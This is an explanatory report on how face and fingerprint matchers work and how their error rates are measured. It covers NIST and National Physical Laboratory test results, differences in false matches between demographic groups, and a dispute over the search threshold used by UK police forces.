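# Error rates of face and fingerprint matching in law enforcement and in laboratory tests

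## How does biometric matching work, and what do its error rates measure?

Biometric matching uses software to compare bodily traits, most often faces and fingerprints, and assess whether two samples come from the same person. Police forces use it to identify suspects in camera footage and people who left fingerprints at crime scenes. Border and immigration agencies use it to check that travellers are the people their documents describe. In most police uses, a person reviews the result before anyone acts on it.

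The best matchers have very low error rates in laboratory tests. Their record in police and border work is uneven and includes arrests of people whom a system had wrongly matched, and agencies publish little about it. Comparing the two kinds of evidence takes care because "error rate" can refer to several different fractions, and the same software can do very well on one and poorly on another.

### From photograph to result

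Suppose police have a still of an unknown man from a shop's security camera. This image is called the probe. The software finds the face, extracts the features that help distinguish faces, and condenses them into a template, a compact set of numbers. In current systems, a neural network trained on large collections of faces produces those numbers. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) note in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that such a network blends scars, expression, age and everything else visible into one template, making it hard to tell afterwards which features produced a match.

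The software has already processed the photographs in the gallery, the stored set of reference images, in the same way. It compares the probe's template with a stored one and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. Alternatively, it sorts the gallery by score and returns the top entries as a candidate list.

A similarity score has meaning only within the matcher that produced it. Developers choose their own scales. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuing public tests of face matchers, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000 as examples. A threshold set for one version of a product may not work for the next. The score is also not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

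Matching faces is hard partly because one person's face varies from picture to picture with lighting, pose, ageing and blur, which lowers the score when two pictures of that person are compared. Different people, especially twins and other relatives, can also look very alike, which raises the score when their pictures are compared. Sometimes the software finds no usable face, so no comparison takes place. The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021), calls this failure to acquire, and testers have to decide how to count it. When Britain's national measurement laboratory, the National Physical Laboratory, tested face search software from the firm Cognitec, it counted such cases as searches that returned nobody (NPL, 2025).

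Fingerprint matching follows the same sequence but uses different features. The most important are minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The feature data for *IARPA N2N (Sequestered)*, a NIST latent print test, also include the core and deltas (landmarks in the flow of the ridges), the general pattern class and a map of ridge quality. Print quality depends heavily on how the print was made. An official can roll a finger across a scanner, or press it flat, and repeat the capture if it fails. Latent prints, which people leave on surfaces unintentionally, are usually partial or distorted, and there is no second attempt.

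### The basic error rates

Biometric matching takes two forms. One-to-one comparison, or verification, checks a claimed identity, such as whether a traveller is the person shown in a passport. One-to-many search, or identification, compares an unidentified face image or fingerprint, called the probe, with a gallery of stored records to find whose it is. Each form has its own pair of error rates, and an invented example with round numbers shows how they differ.

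A tester sets the threshold at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. She runs 1,000 mated pairs, each with two photographs of the same person, and 20 score below 60. The false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of mated pairs the system rejects, is therefore 2%. She then runs 100,000 non-mated pairs, each showing two different people, and 10 score 60 or more. The false match rate (FMR), the share of non-mated pairs the system accepts, is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

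The same matcher, at the same threshold, then searches a gallery of 1,000 people. The tester runs 1,000 mated searches, for people who are in the gallery, and 20 fail to return the right entry. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is therefore 2%, and the true positive identification rate (TPIR), which is one minus the FNIR, is 98%. She also runs 1,000 non-mated searches, for people who are not in the gallery. In 95 of these, at least one gallery entry scores 60 or more, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 9.5%.

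The miss rate has stayed the same, while the false positive rate is 950 times as high. Nothing about the matcher has changed. Each non-mated search contains 1,000 comparisons, and each comparison is another chance for a stranger to reach the threshold. If the comparisons are independent and the gallery holds N people, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. With 10,000 people in the gallery instead of 1,000, the tester's matcher would return a stranger in about 63% of non-mated searches. Real police galleries are far larger. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology. At a false match rate of one in a million, the rule predicts an average of about 16 wrong records at or above the threshold for every search of a gallery that size. The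 usual remedy is a higher threshold.

The formula does not hold for every product. Some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the gallery, and others index the gallery and compare the probe with only part of it. NIST notes that for some of these systems, the FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. In such cases, one-to-one results are a poor guide to how the same developer's search product will perform, so the search product needs to be tested separately.

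None of these rates is the chance that a particular match is wrong. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a gallery of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. The FPIR is 1 in 2,000, which produces five false positives a day. If one real cheat comes in that day and the system recognises him, five of the six matches are wrong. The FPIR is calculated only over non-mated searches, but the share of matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the people searched are in the gallery, which the software does not determine.

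### Moving the threshold

On a chart, the scores from mated comparisons can be drawn as one hump and the scores from non-mated comparisons as another, further to the left. The threshold is a vertical line. Mated scores to the left of the line are misses, and non-mated scores on the line or to its right are false matches. If the humps overlap, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of error. Moving the line to the right reduces false matches but increases misses, and moving it to the left does the reverse.

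NPL measured this trade-off in its Cognitec test, running 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against a gallery of about 180,000 images, most of them police custody photographs.

| Threshold | TPIR | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds another 7 in every 100 people who are in the gallery, with a false positive in fewer than 3 in every 100 non-mated searches. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds fewer than one more in 100 but raises the false positive rate twelvefold. A supplier could truthfully advertise a hit rate of 99.8% or a false positive rate of zero for this software, but not both at one setting. An error rate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with its threshold and the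 corresponding rate for the opposite error.

With good photographs, the humps of mated and non-mated scores can separate completely. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same pictures to test a matcher from another firm, Idemia. Mated scores ran from 3,981 to 18,922, and the best score in each non-mated search ran from 1,077 to 3,051, so any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 gave no errors of either kind. This excludes one pair of identical twins among the test subjects, whose scores against each other fell within the range typical of a single person. The pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, and NPL warns that both ranges can shift with image quality, so a police force may have to tune the threshold to its own images.

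### Searches with no threshold

Many police searches apply no threshold. The operator asks for a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 10 or 200, and the software returns that many of the most similar faces in the gallery, however low their scores. If the person in the search photo is in the gallery, he will probably be near the top of the list, but the software returns just as many candidates when he is absent, and all of them are other people.

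In such a search the FPIR is always 100%, so ISO/IEC does not regard it as a meaningful measure there. Testers can still measure the miss rate at a given rank, which is how often the right person fails to appear at or above a given position on the list, such as first or among the first 50. With no threshold, the Cognitec software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches. But a test of this kind searches only for people who are in the gallery. Kim and colleagues call this task closed retrieval and contrast it with open search, where the system must also be able to conclude that a face belongs to nobody on file. A detective with a picture of an unknown man does not know whether the man is in the gallery, and so does not know which task applies.

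### The main uses, and who bears each error

Retrospective face recognition uses a stored image to search for a face after an event. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. Live face recognition scans passers-by and compares their faces with a watchlist, a gallery that police assemble for each deployment. In operator-initiated face recognition, an officer photographs one person with a phone and searches for that face on the spot.

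Border verification compares a traveller with the photograph in a document, although some airports instead search a small gallery of the passengers due on a flight. A ten-print check uses prints from all ten fingers of someone who is present, such as an arrested person or a visa applicant, to search for earlier records. A latent print search compares a mark from a crime scene with stored prints. It resembles the fixed-length face search. NIST's test of latent print software always requests a list of 100 candidates from a gallery of about 1.6 million people.

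The same two errors land on different people in each use.

| Use | A false positive harms | A false negative harms |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective face recognition | A person in the gallery, who may become a suspect | Victims and the public |
| Live face recognition | A passer-by, whom police may stop | The public, or a missing person on the watchlist |
| Operator-initiated face recognition | The person in front of the officer | The public, or someone who needs help and cannot give a name |
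| Border verification | The state, which admits an impostor | The genuine traveller, who faces delay and questions |
| Ten-print check | The person who acquires a stranger's record | The agency, which misses an earlier identity |
| Latent print search | A person in the gallery, who may become a suspect | Victims, and any innocent suspect whom the print would have cleared |

In a retrospective search, the person at risk of a false match may never have been near the crime and has no way of knowing that the search took place. In live use, a false alert can harm the person on the watchlist as well as the passer-by who sets it off. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) raises the concern that the system may log the person on the watchlist as present somewhere he never was.

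The uses also differ in how many of the people scanned have a true match. At a boarding gate, almost every traveller is who he claims to be, so most errors that staff see are false negatives. Almost everyone who passes a watchlist camera is not on the list, so even a tiny FPIR can produce false alerts when the camera scans tens of thousands of faces a day. For live use, police usually report the false alert rate, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This rate is close to the FPIR as long as very few of the passers-by are on the watchlist.

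### Kinds of test, and the police decision

ISO/IEC distinguishes three ways of measuring these error rates. A technology evaluation runs a matcher on stored samples. It is easy to repeat and can cover millions of comparisons, and the tester knows in advance which pairs come from the same person. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a whole system, including the camera, in a mock setting. An operational evaluation measures a system where it is actually used, on the people it is meant for. In that setting, the tester often does not know people's true identities, so a wanted person who walks past unrecognised is not counted as an error.

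A test that uses realistic footage can still be a technology evaluation. For the Corsight evaluation, NPL used video from five real police deployments in 2022, during which recruits walked through the crowd past the cameras. This was a technology evaluation because the software processed the footage later, offline. The footage includes sunhats, sunglasses and a busy pavement, but the test does not cover what an officer does with an alert.

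Police decide whether to act on a match. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, a trained operator examines the results of a retrospective search and an investigating officer then reviews any match, while in live use an officer on the street decides what to do. The system can therefore make an error without police making a wrong decision, and vice versa. An operator may discard a false match within seconds, before it harms anyone. The software may also correctly identify a man in shop footage, and police may then arrest him although he was only a customer. When a search with no threshold returns 200 lookalikes, the software has done what its operator asked, and the misidentification happens when somebody picks one of them. A matcher's FPIR therefore does not measure the risk of a wrongful arrest, and it cannot be worked out from a count of wrongful arrests.

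## How accurate is face recognition in laboratory tests?

The best-known accuracy figures for face recognition come from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which NIST called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until July 2023. On good front-on portraits, the leading matchers fail to find about one person in a thousand when they search a gallery of 12 million. Miss rates are much higher with poorer pictures or with weaker or older software.

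### How NIST runs the tests

To get a score from NIST, a developer writes its software to fit NIST's published interface, runs it through a validation package and submits it, according to *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, from the trade news site Biometric Update. Entry is free and open to developers in any country, and each can submit a new version as often as every four months. NIST runs the software without inspecting the code, on photographs that developers never see, so nobody can train or adjust a matcher on them beforehand.

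NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) drew mainly on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST's test pictures vary in quality, and it reports results separately for each type. Visa photographs are the cleanest because an attendant takes them with a dedicated camera, in a uniform pose and good light, and the subject wears no glasses. Border photographs are of medium quality, with more variation in pose, cropping and exposure. Mugshots are mostly front-on, but one test searches with profile views. Webcam and kiosk pictures are even harder to match. Results labelled "visa-border" and "mugshot-mugshot" therefore come from different tasks, even for the same software.

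For searches, NIST publishes two sets of tables. One set uses a high threshold, which NIST recommends for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in. The other uses no threshold and gives miss rates by rank, for uses such as police investigations. The default table shows only each developer's most accurate algorithm, so it omits weaker versions that customers may still be using.

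### The latest figures

In March 2026, NIST's one-to-one test held results for more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID, a newcomer, ranked 112th at comparing one border photograph with another. Its false non-match rate (FNMR) was 1.08% at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives FNMRs for border photographs compared with reference portraits at an FMR of one in 100,000, a threshold that allows false matches ten times as often.

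NIST's largest one-to-many test searches a gallery of mugshots of 12 million people. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in that test, in NIST's other mugshot searches and in the visa-border search, but it gave no error rates. Kim and colleagues quote a miss rate (FNIR) of 0.13% from NIST's tests, against a gallery of 12.4 million. They describe the task as visa-to-border matching, but NIST's gallery of that size holds mugshots, so they probably mislabeled it.

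According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, which summarises NIST's results as of April 2023, NIST set the threshold for its main search results so that 0.3% of searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a match. This is a strict standard for a gallery of 12 million because, if each comparison is independent, it allows a false match in only about one comparison in four billion. A matcher that meets it and still finds more than 99.8% of the people who are in the gallery distinguishes faces extremely well.

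Ranks are harder to interpret than error rates. Iris ID ranked 112th, for example, though its error rate was only 1.08%. The order also changes quickly. In July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, the developer QazSmartVision led five of the search categories. Thirteen months later, IDEMIA claimed the lead in most of them. In between, NIST closed the tests for several weeks to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets, so scores from before and after the break may be based on different pictures.

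At error rates this low, mistakes in the test data matter. NIST (2021) removed some unsuitable images from its mugshot tests, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate. Data mistakes also affect false positives. In the 12-million search, some of the highest "non-mated" scores come from one person listed under two identities, and others come from twins and siblings. A small part of the error in the tables is therefore bad labelling, and the leading algorithms' true error rates may be slightly lower than the published ones.

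### Old software and new scores

The April 2023 results are out of date, but they show how widely algorithms tested by NIST can vary in performance. Only 45 of the 105 search algorithms found more than 99% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots at the 0.3% setting, even though these were the easiest pictures in the programme.

The age of the algorithm also makes a large difference. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about the NIST tests that Grother helps to run, gives matchers' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Matchers from 2024 and 2025, made by Idemia and Paravision, gave the pair scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. A 2014 matcher from NEC gave a score that one in 500 pairs of strangers would reach, and a 2014 matcher from Cogent gave a score that 48% would reach. This is a single pair, which Grother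 presumably picked to make the point, but he also describes the gains across the field as broad and durable, and lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk.

A police force that runs a 2019 version of a product cannot quote the score of the same company's 2026 version, because the neural network behind the product may be entirely different. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that a new version of one company's matcher ranked 178th at comparing visa and border photographs, while the version before it ranked 289th. The newest version tested may not be on sale, since developers can submit prototypes. To find the figure that applies to its own system, a force needs to ask its supplier exactly which version it runs and look up NIST's result for that version, if there is one. Grother advises agencies to write contracts that let them replace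 the software regularly.

### Good portraits and poorer pictures

In the same April 2023 results, accuracy depends heavily on the picture. In this table, "accuracy" is the share of mated searches or pairs that the software got right. The searches use the 0.3% setting, and the one-to-one comparisons use an FMR of one in a million or one in 100,000.

| Task | Algorithms that reached the mark |
|---|---|
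| Search: mugshot against 1.6 million mugshots | 45 of 105 above 99% |
| Search: mugshot against 3 million mugshots, taken 12 or more years apart | 3 above 99% |
| Search: webcam picture against 1.6 million mugshots | 3 above 99% |
| Search: profile view against 1.6 million front-on mugshots | 3 above 90% |
| One-to-one: posed photograph against visa photograph | 233 of 503 above 99% |
| One-to-one: unposed photograph against kiosk photograph | None above 99% |

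The second row changes both the size of the gallery and the age of the pictures, so it is unclear which reduced accuracy more. Other NIST results isolate the effect of time. Grother reports on searches of 1.6 million airport entry photographs with software that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024. When the stored picture showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the software missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60, and some other developers' algorithms did much better with teenagers.

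Face matchers have improved since 2023, but more on some tests than on others. When Paravision released a new generation of its software in 2025, it calculated from the NIST results that errors had fallen by 66.6% in the search with profile mugshots but by only 6.9% in the one-to-one comparison of border and kiosk photographs. These are one company's figures for its own product, but they suggest that a developer can improve much more on profile views than on unposed kiosk photographs.

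Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which face recognition should work, including pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and anything that hides the face. One strict portrait standard, for example, allows the head to turn or nod by no more than 5 degrees and tilt sideways by no more than 8. The best software now works far outside those limits. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with leading algorithms. Those from about 2023 ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when he searched with pictures of himself in sunglasses or with his head turned 60 degrees. The 2026 algorithms did the same with a full profile. They still failed to find the portrait in the top 50 with one picture, and with another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15. The demonstration used only one person, so it doesn't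 provide an error rate.

Faces are even harder to recognize in video, because people walking past a camera do not pose for it. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, published in 2017, tested 36 algorithms from 16 suppliers and found recognition much more difficult in video of this kind than in conventional portraits. Developers submitted the algorithms in December 2015, so the error rates do not show how accurate current products are.

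NIST began a new round of video testing in January 2024. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), developers received report cards from the first phase by July and could submit software for the second until early September. The planned footage is much closer to what police work with than portraits are. It includes NIST's recordings from 300 metres or more, where air turbulence can blur a face, and from high cameras that look steeply down. It also reuses material from the earlier round, such as airport crowds and the kind of crime-scene footage a convenience store might record. NIST's use of a separate test for video is a reason not to apply a mugshot score to a street camera.

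### What the tests leave out

FRTE starts with a photo that has already been taken and ends with a score or a list of candidates. Grother's diagram of a police search also includes the scene, the camera and a person who reviews the candidates the algorithm returns. He notes that a vast amount of research goes into the algorithm, but the result also depends on the reviewer's training, aptitude, fatigue and time.

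A 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security gives some idea of how much the camera can matter. The department had 575 volunteers walk through four camera systems in groups of two and four while other people passed on either side, then ran the pictures through ten matching algorithms. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the best combination of camera and algorithm correctly identified 97.4% of the volunteers and the median one 93%. The worst identified 64.4% of those in groups of two and 59.8% of those in groups of four. The department attributed about 97% of the errors to the cameras and 3% to the algorithms. Even with willing volunteers in a purpose-built test site, almost none of the errors were of the kind that NIST's FRTE measures, so a buyer who chose among the ten algorithms by their NIST scores would have addressed little of the problem.

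The test also excludes the choice of probe, because NIST supplies each algorithm with a fixed picture, whereas an investigator with a minute of footage has to decide which frame to search with. NIST's gallery also differs from the ones agencies search. NIST publishes false positive rates by sex and region of birth, but warns that they depend on who is in its gallery and do not carry over to others. The rates can differ greatly between these groups, and using one overall threshold hides the differences.

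### The argument over benchmark scores

NIST argues for testing algorithms on stored photographs because such tests are controlled, comparable and large. Every algorithm gets the same pictures, so if one misses half as many people as another, the software must be the reason. Only a very large test can measure very rare errors. To observe even ten false matches at a rate of one in a million, a tester needs about ten million comparisons of people whose identities are certain, which no street trial could supply.

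Critics object less to the tests than to how organisations use the scores. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) call the NIST benchmark invaluable for tracking progress. But they argue that it has become central to legitimising the spread of face recognition, including its use by London's Metropolitan Police, because figures as high as 99.95% seem to predict how a system will perform in the street. They say such figures are poor predictors because the test pictures are too good, the galleries are too small, and the people in them do not represent those whom the police will scan.

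The first objection is right about the headline figures but less so about the programme as a whole. Canmetin and colleagues acknowledge the webcam pictures, which they put at 14% of the dataset, but NIST also tests profiles, kiosk photographs and video, and publishes the results, which are worse. Vendors, however, will naturally advertise their mugshot scores. The second objection matters more for some uses than for others. A gallery of 12 million is not far short of the 16.5 million facial records in Britain's Police National Database, but it is tiny beside collections gathered from the internet, the largest of which reportedly holds 50 billion faces. For the third objection, Canmetin and colleagues take their example not from NIST but from an NPL evaluation that the Metropolitan Police relies on. That evaluation included few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger, although police use live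 face recognition in places where children are present.

In response to the broader charge, Grother says that a benchmark measures performance and is not a certificate or a procurement decision. He says that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. Even then, he adds caveats, including twins, disguises and demographic differences. His statement is more careful than most advertising, but it gives an investigator little assurance because she usually can't check whether the person is in the database, even though she can check which algorithm she is using.

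The distinction between measuring and endorsing a matcher is also less clear in practice. Biometric Update describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and NIST says the tests should help government and law enforcement decide where and how to deploy the technology. Agencies can properly use the scores to rule out weak matchers before testing their own cameras, galleries and staff. There is little evidence that agencies run their own tests. The Bipartisan Policy Center found in 2023 that several vendors said they tested systems with customers, but that the results often stayed private and that no independent body published operational tests across different settings. Canmetin and colleagues want researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments, and suggest that legislators consider binding minimum accuracy levels for high-stakes uses.

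## How much do false matches differ between groups of people?

False match rates can differ greatly between women and men, between age groups and between people of different origins, and an average rate does not show these differences. Testers call such a difference a demographic differential. At the same threshold, many matchers produce ten or even a hundred times as many false matches for one group as for another, while a few search products show no detectable difference.

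### The 2019 NIST study

Much of the early debate relied on two studies in which software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph did poorly on Black women. Guessing sex is a different task from recognising an individual. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured differences between groups in face recognition for NIST. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, visa portraits, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the others, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

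False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In one-to-one comparisons of the application portraits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Among the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

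Miss rates differed much less between groups, usually by a factor below 3, and the ranking of the groups depended on the type of photograph. Black people had the lowest miss rates in the mugshots, but in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates than others. Grother and colleagues warn that the mugshot result may have nothing to do with race, because the time between two photographs also affects miss rates and could have differed between groups.

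One-to-many search algorithms usually had the same differences in error rates between groups as one-to-one algorithms, but some developers, including Idemia, supplied accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positive rates. This may be because a search algorithm can adjust each score in light of the others, for example by lowering the scores of a face that resembles many strangers, while a one-to-one algorithm has only one score.

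The study used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, and it did not investigate what caused the differences.

### One threshold, different scores

The immediate cause of differences in false match rates is that agencies apply one threshold to everybody, although pairs of strangers tend to get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. In an invented example, scores between strangers in group A follow a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 60. About one pair of strangers in 32,000 reaches it. In group B, the curve has the same shape but is centred on 30. About one pair in 740 reaches the threshold, so the false match rate is 43 times as high as in group A.

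A shift of 10 points has this effect because the threshold is far out in the tail of both curves, where the number of pairs falls steeply. Raising the threshold to 70 cuts the rates to about one in 3.5 million for group A and one in 32,000 for group B. False matches become much rarer in both groups, but the ratio between their rates grows from 43 to 110. A ratio is therefore of little use without the rates themselves.

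An agency could in theory set a separate threshold for each group, but NIST points out that a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the probe image. Many academic studies still compare groups at equal false positive rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Grother and colleagues object that this hides the differences in false positives and misstates how often the system misses true matches. They want testers to report both error rates for every group at the one threshold a system would use.

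The overall false match rate also depends on which people are paired. Two people picked at random will often differ in sex, age or origin, which makes them easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing strangers of the same sex, age and race raised the false positive rate about a hundredfold.

Software may give strangers from one group higher similarity scores because the developer trained it on too few faces from that group. The results for Chinese-developed algorithms fit this explanation but do not prove it. According to NIST, poor photography mainly causes misses, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin, overexposes fair skin, or catches a very tall or short person at an angle. False matches arise mostly because two faces are similar, and they occur even in pristine pictures. Better lighting should therefore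 reduce misses among dark-skinned people, but it is unlikely to eliminate the difference in false matches between groups.

### NIST's current measures

Algorithms are hard to compare by eye when there are eight or fifty groups. In July 2022 NIST published a report on ways to summarise the differences in a single number, and an international standard has since made two of them mandatory. The first is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean that error rates are more even across groups. The second is the highest error rate of any group divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates.

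The geometric mean is a better baseline than the ordinary average for judging how far the worst group's false match rate is from the others, because one very high rate raises it much less. Suppose three groups each have one false match per 100,000 comparisons and a fourth has 100. The ordinary average is about 26, and the worst group's rate is about four times that. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 100, is about 3.2, and the worst group's rate is about 32 times that.

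For its one-to-one table, last updated in March 2025, NIST compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then reports the lowest and highest false match rates among the 50 combinations of five regions, five age groups and two sexes.

The one-to-many table covers women and men from four regions, for a total of eight groups. NIST's examples from this table show that algorithms still vary widely. In one example, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the Eastern European rate. In other results NIST cites, the rate is no more than three times as high.

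The make-up of the gallery distorts these ratios. It contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women, so an East Asian woman's picture has far more chances to match a stranger who looks similar. If false matches occur mostly within a group, and the rates are low enough to rise in proportion to the group's size, the false match rate per comparison is about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. By this rough calculation, the problem is almost equally severe for East Asian and West African women, although their ratios are 200 and 19.

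### The matcher behind Britain's Police National Database

UK police use a Cognitec matcher to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database, which numbered about 19 million by late 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the errors for each group in the Cognitec test described earlier.

NPL used 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Their pictures included custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies. The gallery held roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The table gives the FPIR for each group.

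| Threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, almost one in ten searches with a Black woman's picture returned a stranger, compared with about one in a thousand for a white woman's. The ratio between the Black and white rates is about 5 at 0.70, 12 at 0.75 and close to 100 at 0.80, so it grows as the rates fall, just as in the bell-curve example. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the figure of 100 is very imprecise. If every volunteer supplied a similar number of pictures, the white rate of 0.04% amounts to about one false positive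 in a total of 1,600 searches, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio drastically.

Rates for whole racial groups hide differences between men and women. Black men had an FPIR of 0.4% at a threshold of 0.80, so the high rate for Black people came almost entirely from women. Among Asian volunteers, men had a higher rate than women (5.3% against 3.0%), but a difference of that size could be chance. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

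At the same setting, miss rates were nearly equal, and the matcher found between 98.7% and 99.4% of the people in each ethnic group who were in the gallery. Clear differences appeared only at 0.90, where it found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black volunteers. A police force that chose 0.90 to avoid biased false matches would therefore have accepted a smaller bias in misses.

### Who ends up on the candidate list

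Most false candidates in a retrospective search belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so whom police search for affects who appears on the candidate lists. NPL estimated this effect by reweighting its non-mated searches to match arrests in England and Wales. The first column below is calculated from the arrest numbers NPL used, and the other columns give NPL's results for the top-ranked candidate.

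| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

When NPL gave all six groups equal numbers of searches, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. When searches were in proportion to arrests, their share fell to 9%, and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. The software and threshold were the same in both cases. NPL therefore concludes that the make-up of the probes can have a larger effect than algorithmic bias on who appears in the results.

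The algorithmic bias can still cause harm. In the reweighted example, Black women account for 1% of the searches but 9% of the false candidates, while white men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the false candidates. Part of this imbalance comes from NPL's gallery, which has as many Asian and Black people as white people in each sex. A gallery with a larger share of white people would return fewer candidates from minorities.

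The threshold makes the list less balanced, but it also leaves most non-mated searches with no candidate. In the arrest-weighted example, only 13% of searches return anyone at a threshold of 0.70. Fewer people in every group are wrongly placed first, and the drop is largest for white men, from 47 to about 4 per 100 searches. For Black women, the number falls from about 4 to just over 1.

A search with no threshold returns the same number of candidates whoever is in the probe image, so Grother and colleagues argue that differences between groups in false positive rates don't matter in such searches. But NPL's figures show that the make-up of the candidate list can still be uneven, and a reviewer chooses from the faces on that list.

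### The dispute over the threshold

Police forces resisted a stricter threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, more than a year before they were published. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

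That drop does not show how many real identifications the forces lost, because a potential match can be wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches in NPL's test, but in police use, three-quarters of the searches that had returned a candidate no longer did. Many of the lost candidates may have been strangers. Alternatively, correct matches from poor camera footage may score much lower than those from NPL's clear photographs, in which case the forces' complaint would be justified. To find out, the forces would have had to check how many of the lost leads were correct, which the reported figures do not show.

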